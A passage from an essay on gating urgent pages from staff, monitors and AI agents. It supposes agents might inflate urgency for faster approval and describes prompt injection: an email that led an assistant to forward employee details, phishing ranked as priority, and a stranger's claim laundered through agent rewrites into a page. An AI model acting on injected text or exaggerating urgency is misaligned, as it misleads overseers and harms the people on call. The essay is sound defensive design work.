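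The share of pages would also fall if the firm's agents sent twice as many trivial notes to the Digest, but the engineer would be no better off. The firm should therefore limit the number of pages and use the share only as a warning sign.

Plants often miss the targets. In a student thesis at the University of Southern Queensland, Hills compared a company's alarm records with the industry standards and found that the percentage of high-priority alarms was five to six times the recommended figure. If that figure was the usual 5%, a quarter or more of the alarms were at the top level.

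Too many alarms can hamper operators when a plant is already in trouble, as happened before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarms were only one of several causes, and reducing their number would not have fixed the valve problem.

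IChemE's glossary defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Engineers usually assign priorities to one fault at a time, but in a flood, one fault sets off many alarms. The firm has the same weakness. If its cloud provider fails, monitors for a dozen services could each send a correct page about the same event, and the gate would have to combine them.

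Hospitals define the top level more narrowly. Har-El's text reserves the "immediate" category for problems likely to injure or kill a patient within seconds to several minutes, such as a heart that has stopped, and adds that few problems belong there. O'Brien describes alarm levels by their effect on caregivers, who must interrupt their current work for a high-priority alarm and replan it for a medium-priority one. That is close to the difference between Page and Queue, so the firm can rule out a Page for any doubtful message that could wait until the engineer finished the current task.

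Under the medical rationale, manufacturers should also consider how reliably an alarm detects the event it stands for. In the San Francisco intensive care units, nearly nine in ten of the monitors' alarms for dangerous heart rhythms were false. A good definition of the top level doesn't prevent false alarms when a sensor wrongly indicates that the conditions are met.

### Why senders mark too much as urgent

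*Priority inflation* is the growth of the share of messages marked urgent, until the mark carries little information. It happens when marking a message urgent brings faster service and has no downside for the sender, even if every sender is careful and honest.

Suppose ten teams each send ten messages to one engineer on the same morning. One message from each team is truly urgent. The engineer needs four minutes per message and takes the marked ones first, in random order. These are the average times until the engineer has dealt with a message:

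| | Truly urgent messages | Ordinary messages of the first team | Ordinary messages of the other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams mark honestly | 22 min | 222 min | 222 min |
| The first team marks everything | 40 min | 40 min | 240 min |
| All teams mark everything | 202 min | 202 min | 202 min |

By marking everything, the first team gets each of its nine ordinary messages handled 182 minutes sooner, and its urgent message 18 minutes later. Let *w* be how many times more a minute's delay costs for an urgent message than for an ordinary one. Marking everything pays if

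9 × 182 > *w* × 18, or *w* < 91.

The result is the same however many other teams already mark everything as urgent, so no team gains by marking honestly. Once every team marks everything, each team's ordinary messages arrive 20 minutes sooner than under honest marking, a total gain of 180 minutes, but its urgent message arrives 180 minutes later. For any *w* between 1 and 91, every team is worse off than under honest marking, even though each made the best choice for itself. The mark also no longer identifies urgent messages, because only one marked message in ten is urgent.

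Charges and quotas can change this calculation, and so can faster ordinary service. Jagwire's *Death of STAT lab tests could be good for patient care*, from Augusta University, reports a proposal to speed up ordinary service in hospital laboratories, which usually aim to return urgent results in 90 minutes and others in four hours. If a laboratory could process nearly everything at the faster speed, doctors would have no reason to ask for special treatment. The firm can't do this for pages, because the engineer's attention is scarce, but it can for approvals. Agents that get an answer on their plans within half an hour have little to gain from calling those plans urgent.

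### Laboratory tests, army messages and donor hearts

The example assumes that senders respond to the incentive. Hospital laboratories have the best records of whether they do. A doctor who orders a test "stat" expects the result within about an hour. *The assessment of stat laboratory test ordering practice* (2014) covers 772,734 tests over ten months at Beth Israel Medical Center, a teaching hospital. Staff ordered 45.2% of them stat, compared with a median of 35.9% across 52 American institutions.

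Some stat orders reflected real need, but exactly how many is unknown because doctors have no agreed standard for when a stat order is appropriate. Need does not explain the differences between similar doctors very well. The stat share ranged from 7% to 49% among first-year medical residents and from 69% to 97% among first-year surgical residents. Doctors also order tests stat for convenience or to send a patient home sooner.

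When supervisors told the heaviest users that they were outliers, without threatening punishment, the average share of tests those users marked stat fell from 71.2% to 55.5%. The share for the next-heaviest users, whom supervisors didn't speak to, fell from 64.6% to 60.2%. So at least part of the marking was a habit that people could drop when asked. But the hospital didn't assign the feedback at random, and people picked for an extreme month tend to be closer to average later. Excluding those months reduced the fall from 15.7 to 11.4 percentage points. The hospital also didn't check whether any patient suffered because a doctor had stopped marking urgent tests.

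CLN's *Bench Matters*, a column for laboratory staff, suggests that a laboratory work out what percentage of stat samples it can handle well before deciding which tests qualify. The firm followed the same order, measuring how much its engineer could handle before defining a Page.

Military networks had explicit urgency levels much earlier, and these became inflated in a different way. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications IV Priority Precedence and Overload*, a study for the US Air Force, describes a "natural upgrading of message precedence in times of stress". An officer sends an urgent message into a crowded network, gets no reply, and doesn't know whether it arrived. The officer then resends it at higher and higher levels, and each copy further delays everyone else's messages. Baran bases this account on hearsay and gives no counts. He adds that supply clerks also rush to submit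 their backlog of requisitions in a crisis, which people called the "underwear ordering effect".

The officer in this account needs confirmation that the message was received. A charge would be the wrong remedy, because the officer isn't seeking an unfair advantage. Baran compares the network to a control system with slow feedback, which tends to swing out of balance, and observes that the danger arises when users cannot tell how long delivery will take. An AI agent that gets no answer may well do what the officer did, so the gate should confirm every message at once and give the time by which somebody will read it. It should also treat a repeat as the same message unless the repeat contains new facts.

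Some military rules limit who may use the top level or what they may use it for. US Department of Commerce criteria reserve Flash, the highest level, for government agencies, and only for matters such as the command of forces essential to defence. A Navy training text, *Navy Mailed Message Program Navgram 119*, caps administrative messages at Priority, two levels below Flash, but lets reports of death or serious illness go one level higher.

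Even a justified urgency mark can fail if it speeds up only part of a message's route. Feldman, Sollfrey and colleagues (1979) found in *Writer-to-Reader Delays in Military Communications Systems* that over a quarter of high-precedence traffic on the main American military network lost several hours in administrative handling, such as waiting for approval or for someone to collect it. Electronic transmission took the least time. A firm should therefore measure a page's delay from when the gate receives the message until the engineer has read it.

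Donor hearts are the hardest case, because the stakes are highest and those claiming urgency know the rules in detail. American hospitals list patients under an urgency status, and the most urgent come first. Before October 2018 there were three broad tiers, and most candidates were in the top one, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*. The new rule created six tiers. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, it also set standard definitions for several conditions and aimed to reduce exceptions, in which a hospital argues that a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a status is as sick as others in it.

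Exceptions became more common instead. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that they rose to about 30–40% of listings and that reviewers approved more than 95% of the requests. Hospitals also changed their treatments. The new rule gave a high status to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that supports a failing heart. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* covers high-urgency patients except those on a more drastic form of life support. The share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42% after the change, while the share with pulmonary hypertension, one measure of how ill they were, rose only from 65% to 67%. In *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, most patients with certain less common heart conditions joined the list in the fourth tier and were in the second when they got a heart, apparently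 because of the pumps.

The records do not quite support calling all of this gaming. The new rule also lowered the status of stable patients with permanent implanted pumps, so doctors had a reason to replace one real treatment with another. Patients on the waiting list do not appear to have been healthier. Deaths fell from 19% to 7%, but the average wait fell even more, from 71 days to 19, so the crude death rate per day of waiting rose. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that in the top two statuses, patients with an exception died less often than those who met the standard criteria, while in the next two they died more often. It concludes that hospitals had placed exceptions roughly where they belonged.

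The pumps are the clearer warning because a rule that ranks patients by treatment gives doctors a reason to choose the higher-ranked treatment. Similarly, if the firm's gate sent a Page whenever an agent halted a live service, an agent could trigger a Page by halting one. A Page should depend on conditions the sender cannot cause, such as failed payments that a separate monitor counts.

The firm has to check how many urgent messages really needed immediate action to tell inflation from a real rise in need. Suppose the share marked urgent doubles from 5% to 10%. If 60% of those messages needed immediate action both before and after, real emergencies have doubled too, and the firm has a more serious problem than mislabeling. If the figure has dropped from 60% to 30%, the number of emergencies is the same and the extra marks are inflation.

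### Whether AI agents overstate urgency

Measurements from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether agents behave like the ten teams, making many needless escalations and missing few necessary ones. Nearly all of the most closely related measurements concern medical cases.

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 400 invented episodes of healthcare work. The models could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person. They missed between a third and nearly all of the required escalations, even when told that a missed escalation was more harmful than a needless one. The models often named the danger sign in their stated reasons and then chose a milder step. One of the researchers wrote the correct answers alone, and no clinician checked them.

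Larger models leaned the other way in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), where they judged whether patients in written cases needed emergency care. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels defined by time, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Twelve models first picked a level from the list and then gave advice in their own words, and the direction of their errors depended on the form of the answer.

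| Test | Missed or rated too low | Needless or rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, small models | 32–97% of required escalations | 0–2% of other cases |
| Yamin and colleagues, larger models | 0–6% of emergencies | 12–28% of other cases |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, picking a level | 2.5–27.7% of all cases | 5.5–31.3% of all cases |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, own words | 14.0–35.7% of all cases | 2.3–8.0% of all cases |

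The results in the second row are less good than they look because many of the alarms were false. Yamin's team had 64 emergencies among 576 cases, so with a false-alarm rate of 12–28%, between half and 70% of the emergency referrals were needless. In a firm where one event in a thousand is an emergency, the same error rates would produce well over a hundred needless pages for each real one.

Time-based levels do not remove all disagreement either. Five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases from *AcuityBench*, and on 217 of them, about a third, they were too divided for a single correct answer. The firm should expect its own staff to disagree about some messages, and should decide in advance which level each recurring type gets.

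Part of the variation comes from unstated priorities. If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as a needless referral, a doctor should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + *R*), which is 17% for *R* = 5. Yamin and colleagues asked models for this probability and for a decision in separate queries, then inferred the *R* each model acted on. This *R* varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Stating a ratio in the prompt moved most models in the right direction, though Claude models moved less than the stated ratio required and small models without reasoning hardly moved.

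DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found the same kind of spread outside medicine, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a firm replaced one model with another, its agents could send far more or far fewer messages even if the work stayed the same.

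Training can correct the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare the costs step by step, and it then made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But it still couldn't estimate how likely it was to be right. When they stopped telling it how accurate the prediction was, it used a made-up figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

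Other tests also show that models judge their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that, before training, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. In the healthcare episodes, average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of emergency triage, found that most models were at least as confident when they seriously underrated a patient's urgency as when they were correct. The gate should therefore estimate the *p* in *p* × *D* > *c* from how often similar reports have proved true, rather than use the agent's stated confidence.

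None of these tests rewarded a model for getting a faster answer, so they measure misjudgement, not whether agents would exaggerate urgency for gain, as the ten teams do. An agent whose training rewards finishing tasks quickly would probably learn to call its requests urgent if that brought faster approval. The firm can remove much of the incentive by not letting agents choose the level. An agent would instead report what is happening, what will happen if nobody acts and by when, what the engineer should do, and where the evidence is. The gate would then use the table to work out the level.

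The gate shouldn't judge urgency by looking for alarming words in the text. Zheng and colleagues tried word-pattern detectors for danger signs, conflicts and missing information, and these reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. But when the researchers rephrased 30 of the trigger phrases, the detectors caught none of them. A form with separate fields avoids that problem, although a source can enter a false deadline as easily as it can write "urgent". The level the gate works out is therefore still only a claim, and how far the gate should act on it depends on the source.

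## Setting the highest level each source may claim

A gate can account for a message's source in two ways. It can weigh each claim separately and page the engineer whenever the claimed harm is large enough and likely enough to be real, or it can apply a ceiling the firm set in advance on how urgent that source's messages may be. Weighing each claim uses more information and seems fairer to the source, so the invented firm needs a good reason to use ceilings.

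### How a source can exploit the usual rule

Weighing claims means applying the earlier comparison, *p* × *D* > *c*, in which the probability times the harm of delay must exceed the cost of interrupting. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a version of this rule for email at Microsoft, in research dating from 1999. The method estimates how much a user loses for each minute a message goes unread, multiplies this by the time until the user would next check the inbox, and alerts the user if the result exceeds the cost of interrupting. If an unread message costs the user $2 a minute and the user would check in half an hour, an alert is worth up to $60 of distraction.

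Horvitz and colleagues had to estimate the rate of loss from the email itself, so they trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages. Its clues included the sender's position in the organisation, whether the user had replied to the sender before, phrases like "right away" and "is critical", and the sender's own high-priority flag. In a check on 200 emails, the scores correlated at 0.9 with one researcher's ratings. The program could forward high-scoring messages to a pager. That was probably good enough for mail between colleagues, but the linear classifier added up the clues, so enough urgent phrases could make up for an unknown sender.

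Research on AI agents still uses this approach. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on it to decide when an AI system should take the initiative. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives every task a "delay weight", adds a penalty for each question an agent sends and each answer a person gives, and looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty. Its example of an urgent task is a supplier decision that holds up a purchase. The calculation works if the firm sets the weight, but if the agent takes the weight from the supplier's email, the supplier decides how urgent the matter is.

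A source can get past the gate by claiming that delay will do enough harm. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm and a source claims that delay will do 10,000. The gate should then page the engineer if the claim has a probability above 0.0001. Few people would give the stranger's email about the payment database a lower probability than that. If the gate does, the stranger can claim 1,000,000 units of harm, and a probability just above 0.000001 is enough.

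The natural reply is that a larger claim deserves a lower probability. Whether this helps depends on how fast the probability falls as the claim grows:

| Claimed loss *D* | *p* × *D* if *p* = 0.5/*D* | *p* × *D* if *p* = 0.05/√*D* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

If *p* is inversely proportional to *D*, no claim reaches the threshold of 1, but if *p* is inversely proportional to the square root of *D*, every claim with *D* above 400 exceeds it.

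The firm needs records to know which curve is right. It has them for its payment monitor, which has sent hundreds of alerts, and it can work out from its accounts what an hour without payments costs, so it can estimate *p* and set its own limit on *D*. Discounting is enough for such a source. For strangers' emails, the firm would have to see about 30,000 emergency claims, all false, before it could be 95% confident that the probability of a claim being true is below 0.0001. Even then, the record would be a poor guide to the next email, because a sender who wants to get through will choose whatever kind of claim the gate still lets through.

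The rule can also produce too many pages when the probabilities are correct. Suppose outsiders send 9,000 false emergency claims a year and one true one, and that the harm from missing the true one is 10,000. Each claim has a probability of about 0.00011 of being true, high enough that the rule requires paging the engineer every time. With three shifts a day, that is about eight pages per shift, twice the firm's budget. The rule uses the same *c* for every message, although the eighth page of a shift does more harm than the first.

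### Why a fixed limit can do better

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a manager depends on an expert who is better informed but always wants somewhat more than the manager does. The standard answer is a cap, which lets the expert choose freely up to a limit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives spending limits and tariff ceilings as examples. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) compares what the manager can achieve by committing to such a rule with what is achievable by judging each piece of advice as it arrives.

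In the simplest version, the right level of response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The source knows the right level but wants *b* more. The gate's loss is the square of the difference between the level it grants and the right one. If the gate weighs each claim, the source exaggerates, the gate discounts the claim, and the source exaggerates further, until exact figures carry no information. At *b* = 0.1, the source can credibly convey at most two levels, roughly "low" and "high", and above *b* = 0.25 it can convey nothing. But if the gate commits to granting every claim up to a cap, the source has no reason to misstate a need below the cap.

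These are the average losses that follow from the formulas in the two papers, with the best possible cap in each row:

| How much more the source wants (*b*) | Weigh each claim | Grant every claim | Grant claims up to a cap | Ignore the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.1, the cap loses less than a third as much as weighing each claim. At *b* = 0.5, the best cap gives every claim the same level, which is the same as ignoring the source. A colleague who would like an answer a little sooner than necessary resembles the top row and can have a high cap. A stranger who wants to wake the engineer regardless of how urgent the matter is falls beyond the bottom row, and their claim of urgency contains no information.

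The model assumes that the source knows the truth and that the gate knows the source's bias. Neither is certain for an AI agent, which may be wrong. A cap also isn't always the best rule. In an example from Jia, the right level is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and the source always wants 0.1 more than the right level. A manager who offers only those two levels gets the right result every time, because a source that wants 0.5 prefers 0.4 to 0.9. The best cap has an average loss of 0.005.

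The four urgency levels work partly like that menu. Most staff who would like an answer before lunch will still choose the Queue over waking a colleague. But the gap between the levels won't stop someone who wants a Page regardless, so the firm also needs ceilings. Jia also proves that if the manager knows only the average need, a cap drawn at random gives a better worst-case guarantee than any fixed one. For a firm, that advantage probably doesn't justify deciding at random whether staff may page someone.

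Computer security offers a more practical argument for fixed limits. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that told an assistant to look up an employee's details and send them on, and said it had full authorisation to do so. The attack worked in half of the tests. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

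OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so the payment system limits how much the worker can refund. A ceiling on each source's urgency limits interruptions in the same way. If a stranger's email fools the agent, it can add a line to the daily summary but can't wake an engineer at night. OpenAI gives no figures for how much such limits reduce harm, but the ceiling prevents this particular harm by design, as long as the system enforcing it correctly identifies where the message came from.

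Ceilings don't replace the weighing of claims. The gate still works out a level from the facts on the form, and then applies

final level = the lower of the worked-out level and the source's ceiling.

The sender's identity is no longer one clue among many, so no amount of urgent wording can outweigh it.

### Grading the sources

The firm needs a way to set ceilings that doesn't depend on who asks most insistently. Five properties of a source matter most.

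The firm cannot grade a source that anyone can impersonate, so each source must first prove its identity. It can do this with a security key login or a cryptographic signature, but not with a name at the bottom of an email.

The firm then checks how exposed the source is to outside text. A program that counts failed payments reads only numbers. An agent that reads error logs is exposed, because a log may contain whatever a stranger typed into a login form. A monitor that uses a language model to summarise customers' complaints is exposed too, and the firm should not treat it as independent just because someone labelled it a monitor.

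A source must also be able to observe the fact it claims. The payment monitor can detect failing payments but not leaked source code. A staff member may be repeating what someone else said.

A source's interest in the outcome corresponds to *b* in the economists' model. An agent that gets faster approval by sounding urgent has such an interest, and so does a supplier waiting for an order.

Accountability means that somebody has to explain a false page and can lose the right to send pages. Staff are accountable in this sense, and the team that runs an agent can be, but the agent itself is not.

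The firm grades five of its sources. "Good" always means safe, so a source with little exposure to outside text gets a "good" in that column:

| Source | Identity | Outside text | Observation | Interest | Accountability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in staff member | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good | Page |
| Payment monitor | Good | Good | Good | Good | Partial | Page |
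| Agent that maintains servers | Good | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial | Queue |
| Agent that reads customers' email | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Queue |
| Unknown sender of an email | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Digest |

A source may page the engineer only if it has no "poor" grade. A source with a proven identity and any "poor" grade may go no higher than the Queue, and one without a proven identity may go no higher than the Digest. The email agent's ceiling covers its own observations, such as losing access to the mailbox. When the agent passes on a customer's claim, the customer's ceiling still applies.

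Adding up points instead would be less safe, because an attacker needs only one weakness. If "good" earned two points and "partial" earned one, the staff member would score seven out of ten and the server agent six. A small improvement elsewhere could then lift the agent to a Page, even though the text in the logs would be as dangerous as before. With the stricter rule, the agent's team knows what it has to fix. If the team builds a separate program that reads only disk and memory figures, that program can earn a Page ceiling.

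These grades are judgements, and no study has tested whether these five properties predict false pages from AI agents. The firm should write down the reason for each grade and review the grade when a source changes, for example when an agent gains access to the web. The firm can later raise or lower a source's grades based on that source's record.

### Systems that grant interruption by permission

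Phone makers and emergency services already decide who may interrupt people before anyone sends a message. Apple's *Managing notifications* describes four levels for app notifications other than calls and messages, and developers can choose among three of them themselves. "Passive" and "active" notifications follow the user's quiet settings. "Time sensitive" notifications override those settings, and Apple tells developers to use this level only for events that are happening now or will happen within an hour. Users can turn the time-sensitive level off for an app that misuses it.

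The fourth level, "critical", plays a sound even when the phone is on silent. Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical* states that it requires an approved entitlement, a permission from Apple. Such alerts typically come from public agencies or from apps that help people manage their health or home. Apple therefore trusts the sender's own label at the lower levels but requires permission for the top one, where a false label does the most harm.

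Google's Android system restricts full-screen notifications. According to Android Open Source Project's *Full-screen intent limits*, the restriction is meant to prevent advertising spam and password theft, since a full-screen notification can imitate a login page. From Android 14, only apps for calls and alarms may show full-screen notifications by default. Google's *Understanding foreground service and full-screen intent requirements* explains how developers declare their app's core function to qualify. Every other app has to ask the user for permission. If an app lacks permission, the phone shows its notification in a smaller form for 60 seconds, so Android lowers the message's level without discarding it, as the firm's gate does.

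Public emergency alerts have the strictest entry rules. More than 1,600 American authorities may send them through a national system, according to *Alerting Authorities*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). To join, an authority has its staff take a course of about two hours, buys compatible software and signs an agreement with FEMA. It then receives a digital certificate that lets it exchange messages with other agencies. To alert the public, it has to apply again, stating which types of alert it will send and for what area, and a state official normally has to sign the application. Tribal governments don't need the state's approval.

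| System | Who grants the top level | What the sender has to show | Without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple critical alerts | Apple | An approved purpose | Lower levels remain available |
| Android full-screen notifications | Google's app store for calls and alarms, otherwise the user | The app's core function, or the user's consent | A smaller notification |
| US public alerts | FEMA, usually with a state official | Training, an agreement, alert types and area | Messages to other agencies only |

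The invented firm can copy the limit on types and areas. Its payment monitor should have a Page ceiling for failed payments only, so that an intruder who takes over the monitor cannot use it to report a fire. Android's rule shows how to let the overseer make exceptions. For example, the duty engineer might allow pages from one agent during a risky two-hour database move.

Apple and Google give permission to an app rather than to each message, so if an approved app repeats what strangers write, the strangers share its permission. This is the confused deputy problem again. A certificate also proves who sent an alert, but not that the alert is true. Apple, Google and FEMA set out these rules without figures on how much abuse they prevent, so the case for the rules rests mainly on reasoning.

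### Ranking messages by their wording

Apple has also tried the opposite approach with Apple Intelligence, which uses AI to pick out the most important messages. In August 2024, Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* reported that a test version marked fraudulent emails as priorities. The filter seemed to use only the text of an email and not the sender's address.

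The problem persisted in the public release. Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025), a January report from Australia, describes a man whose iPhone summarised and prioritised an email about A$751.23 of income tax that he supposedly had to declare. Others posted similar screenshots, and Apple did not respond to Crikey's request for comment. These cases probably involved the ranking of email, because the separate feature that ranks all notifications first appeared in a test version in February, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.4 Adds Apple Intelligence Priority Notifications Feature* (2025). Apple left that feature off by default.

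After the release of iOS 18.4, heise online's *New AI sorting* described an email about a fake refund of 376 francs that appeared at the top of a Swiss journalist's "Important" inbox. The email named no company and urged the reader to act now. Apple Mail labeled it "Time-sensitive transaction", apparently because of the same wording the scammer had used to make a person hurry.

These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how many scam messages the software ranked low, and Apple's exact method is unknown. But they show the same weakness as the 1999 classifier. Scammers are practised at making messages sound urgent, so a ranking that relies on wording will place some of their messages above calmly written ones from honest senders.

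Apple has since given the sender more weight. In iOS 26, users can move texts from unknown senders to a separate list, and Apple (2025) describes a similar option for calls, in which the phone asks an unknown caller for a name and a reason before it rings. The software also disables links in messages that it filters as spam. In iOS 27, users can still turn on AI ranking of notifications. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, when AI decides what may break through a quiet period, the user's explicit choices to allow or silence particular people and apps override the AI's judgement. Apps can also receive a warning that their user may be falling for a scam, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 helps apps detect when a user may be getting scammed*. The warning may prevent a loss, but it comes after the scammer already has the user's attention.

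A source can still get past its limit by wording a message as urgent. Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* lists verification codes, alerts and "urgent requests" as time-sensitive messages. These notify the user by default, even when they come from an unknown sender, and stay in the main list for eight hours. The exception is understandable, because a login code is useless in a hidden folder. But an unknown sender has no history to judge by, so the phone presumably has to decide from the text, and a scammer can write an urgent request. The firm could make a narrower exception, for a code that the engineer requested a minute earlier.

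### Shutting out newcomers and lone witnesses

Ceilings favour sources that already have permission. Han reports in *I can't understand Apple's Critical Alert policy* that Apple refused critical alerts to a small app that reminds people to take their medicine, although Apple's own Health app uses them for the same purpose. Apple wrote in its rejection that apps that "can't enforce that usage" were unlikely candidates. The developers of a sleep app report in *How to get Critical Alerts entitlement for custom alarm clock?* that Apple twice refused their request for an alarm that has to sound when the phone is on silent.

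Even PagerDuty, whose service wakes engineers for urgent problems, once failed to get permission to send critical alerts. In *Iphone app*, an undated thread on its user forum, an employee explains that Apple was then limiting them to health, home security and public safety. All three accounts come from the side that was refused, and if a company approved everyone, its top level would soon stop distinguishing the most urgent alerts. But the accounts suggest that a gatekeeper can refuse a legitimate use because it fits no category on the list.

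Android's rule handles alarm clocks better because it covers any app whose core function is setting alarms, whoever made it. The firm should likewise base each source's ceiling on what the source can observe and prove, not on seniority. A manager who has heard a rumour should not outrank the technician who is looking at the failing server. The firm should also publish its criteria and, when it refuses a request, explain why and say what would change the decision. Permissions should expire after, say, six months, so that old sources must meet the same standard as new ones.

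A harder problem is that the least trusted source is sometimes the only one that knows about an emergency. A customer may notice that the firm's payment page sends card details to a criminal's website, while every monitor reports normal sales. A security researcher whom nobody at the firm knows may find its customer records for sale. Both would write from unknown addresses, so their messages would go into the daily summary. In a milder case, a writer at the technology site 9to5Mac allowed only time-sensitive texts from unknown senders, missed several important messages and nearly turned the screening off.

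In the economists' model, ignoring a source causes a loss of 0.083, however honest the source is that day. The firm's Digest ceiling causes a similar loss, which is greatest in the rare case where waiting until the next summary is a disaster. Raising the ceiling for all strangers would not solve this, because the customer's warning would then compete with thousands of false ones for the same four pages. The firm can reduce the loss by giving customers a signed-in form for reporting fraud, which at least makes their identity certain. It can also let a stranger's claim start one of the checks that can raise a message above its ceiling, such as loading the payment page and recording where the card details go.

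## Keeping the limit when agents summarise and pass on messages

When an agent passes on a stranger's claim, the stranger's ceiling should still apply. But agents rarely forward an email unchanged. They combine it with other material and write a report in their own words. The report then no longer shows where the claim came from, so the gate may apply the agent's higher ceiling instead.

### One email, three agents

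Suppose the stranger's email about the payment database arrives while the server agent is moving that database to new machines. The duty engineer has allowed this agent to page during the two-hour move. The agent that reads customers' email opens a ticket, another agent sorts the tickets by topic, and the server agent picks up the ones about databases.

| Writer | Text | Limit if only the writer's ceiling counts | Limit if the origin counts too |
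|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | An intruder is wiping your payment database, and every minute counts | Digest | Digest |
| Email agent | Customer reports that someone is deleting payment data | Queue | Digest |
| Sorting agent | Someone is deleting payment data, minutes left to act | Queue | Digest |
| Server agent | Data loss during the move, cut off the unknown account now | Page | Digest |

If the gate checks only the last writer, the email gains one level when the email agent rewrites it and another when the server agent does. The engineer is woken for a claim that the firm wanted to keep in the daily summary, even though none of the agents lied. The sorting agent dropped the words "customer reports", which probably looked like clutter, so the server agent could not tell a stranger's claim from a colleague's finding.

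To prevent this, the gate counts everyone who had a part in the message:

final level = min(*L*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub>).

*L* is the level the gate works out from the facts on the form, and the *c*'s are the ceilings of all the sources that influenced the message, including the agents that passed it on. In the example, the minimum of Page, Digest, Queue, Queue and Page is Digest.

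A source can influence a message without appearing in it. If the server agent pages because of the email but mentions only its own readings, the email still counts as a source, because the agent would not have paged without it. The agent also doesn't gain the payment monitor's ceiling by attaching one of the monitor's graphs, because the agent chose which graph to send and when. If the monitor's own readings warrant a page, it can send one directly.

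### Where the rule comes from

The rule dates from Biba (1977), *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, which gave every program and file an integrity level reflecting how far others may rely on it. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. At the invented firm, this policy would forbid the email agent from reading email while it had a Queue ceiling.

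Biba also described a more lenient "low-water-mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but sinks to the level of the lowest thing it has read. Let *a* be an agent's current level, which starts at its ceiling. When the agent reads an item with level *x*, its level becomes min(*a*, *x*). After *n* items it is

*a*<sub>n</sub> = min(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>).

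Everything the agent then writes carries the label *a*<sub>n</sub>, and the next agent to read it takes the minimum again. The label at the end of a chain is therefore the lowest ceiling of anyone who contributed, regardless of the order or number of agents. Rewriting the message cannot raise this label. The gate needs only the label, which has four possible values, and not the message's history.

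Averaging the limits would not give this protection. Suppose Digest counts as 1, Queue as 2 and Page as 3, and an agent reads one stranger's email, limited to Digest, and nine readings from the payment monitor, each allowed to Page. The average is 2.8, which rounds to a Page. A stranger's email could therefore lead to a Page once the agent had read enough trustworthy material.

The guarantee holds only for influences that the system records. If the email agent copies the claim into a shared spreadsheet that has no labels, and the server agent reads it there, the system can no longer trace where the claim came from. The firm should therefore treat anything without a label as outside content.

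Biba wrote about programs and files, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI agents, because they too read mainly through software that can log each step. The rule is harsher for agents, though. An engineer can often show that a conventional program keeps one file's contents out of an unrelated result, but any text in a language model's working memory might affect any sentence it writes, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which text did. So the safe assumption is that everything the agent has read influenced everything it wrote later.

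### What one web page costs

On that assumption, an agent that reads a single web page falls to Digest and stays there. Security researchers call this gradual spread of restrictive labels *label creep*. If one in twenty items an agent reads comes from outside, the chance that it has read no outside items after *n* items is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 36% after 20 items and 8% after 50. The restriction also spreads between agents that share notes, so one email summarised in a log that all 40 agents read would bring them all down to Digest.

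Suppose the server agent looks up an error code on a public website at 9 a.m. At 2 p.m. it finds a disk that will be full in four hours. A warning about the disk would normally go into the Queue, giving the engineer time to deal with it. Under the strict rule it goes into the daily summary, and the engineer reads it after the disk has filled up.

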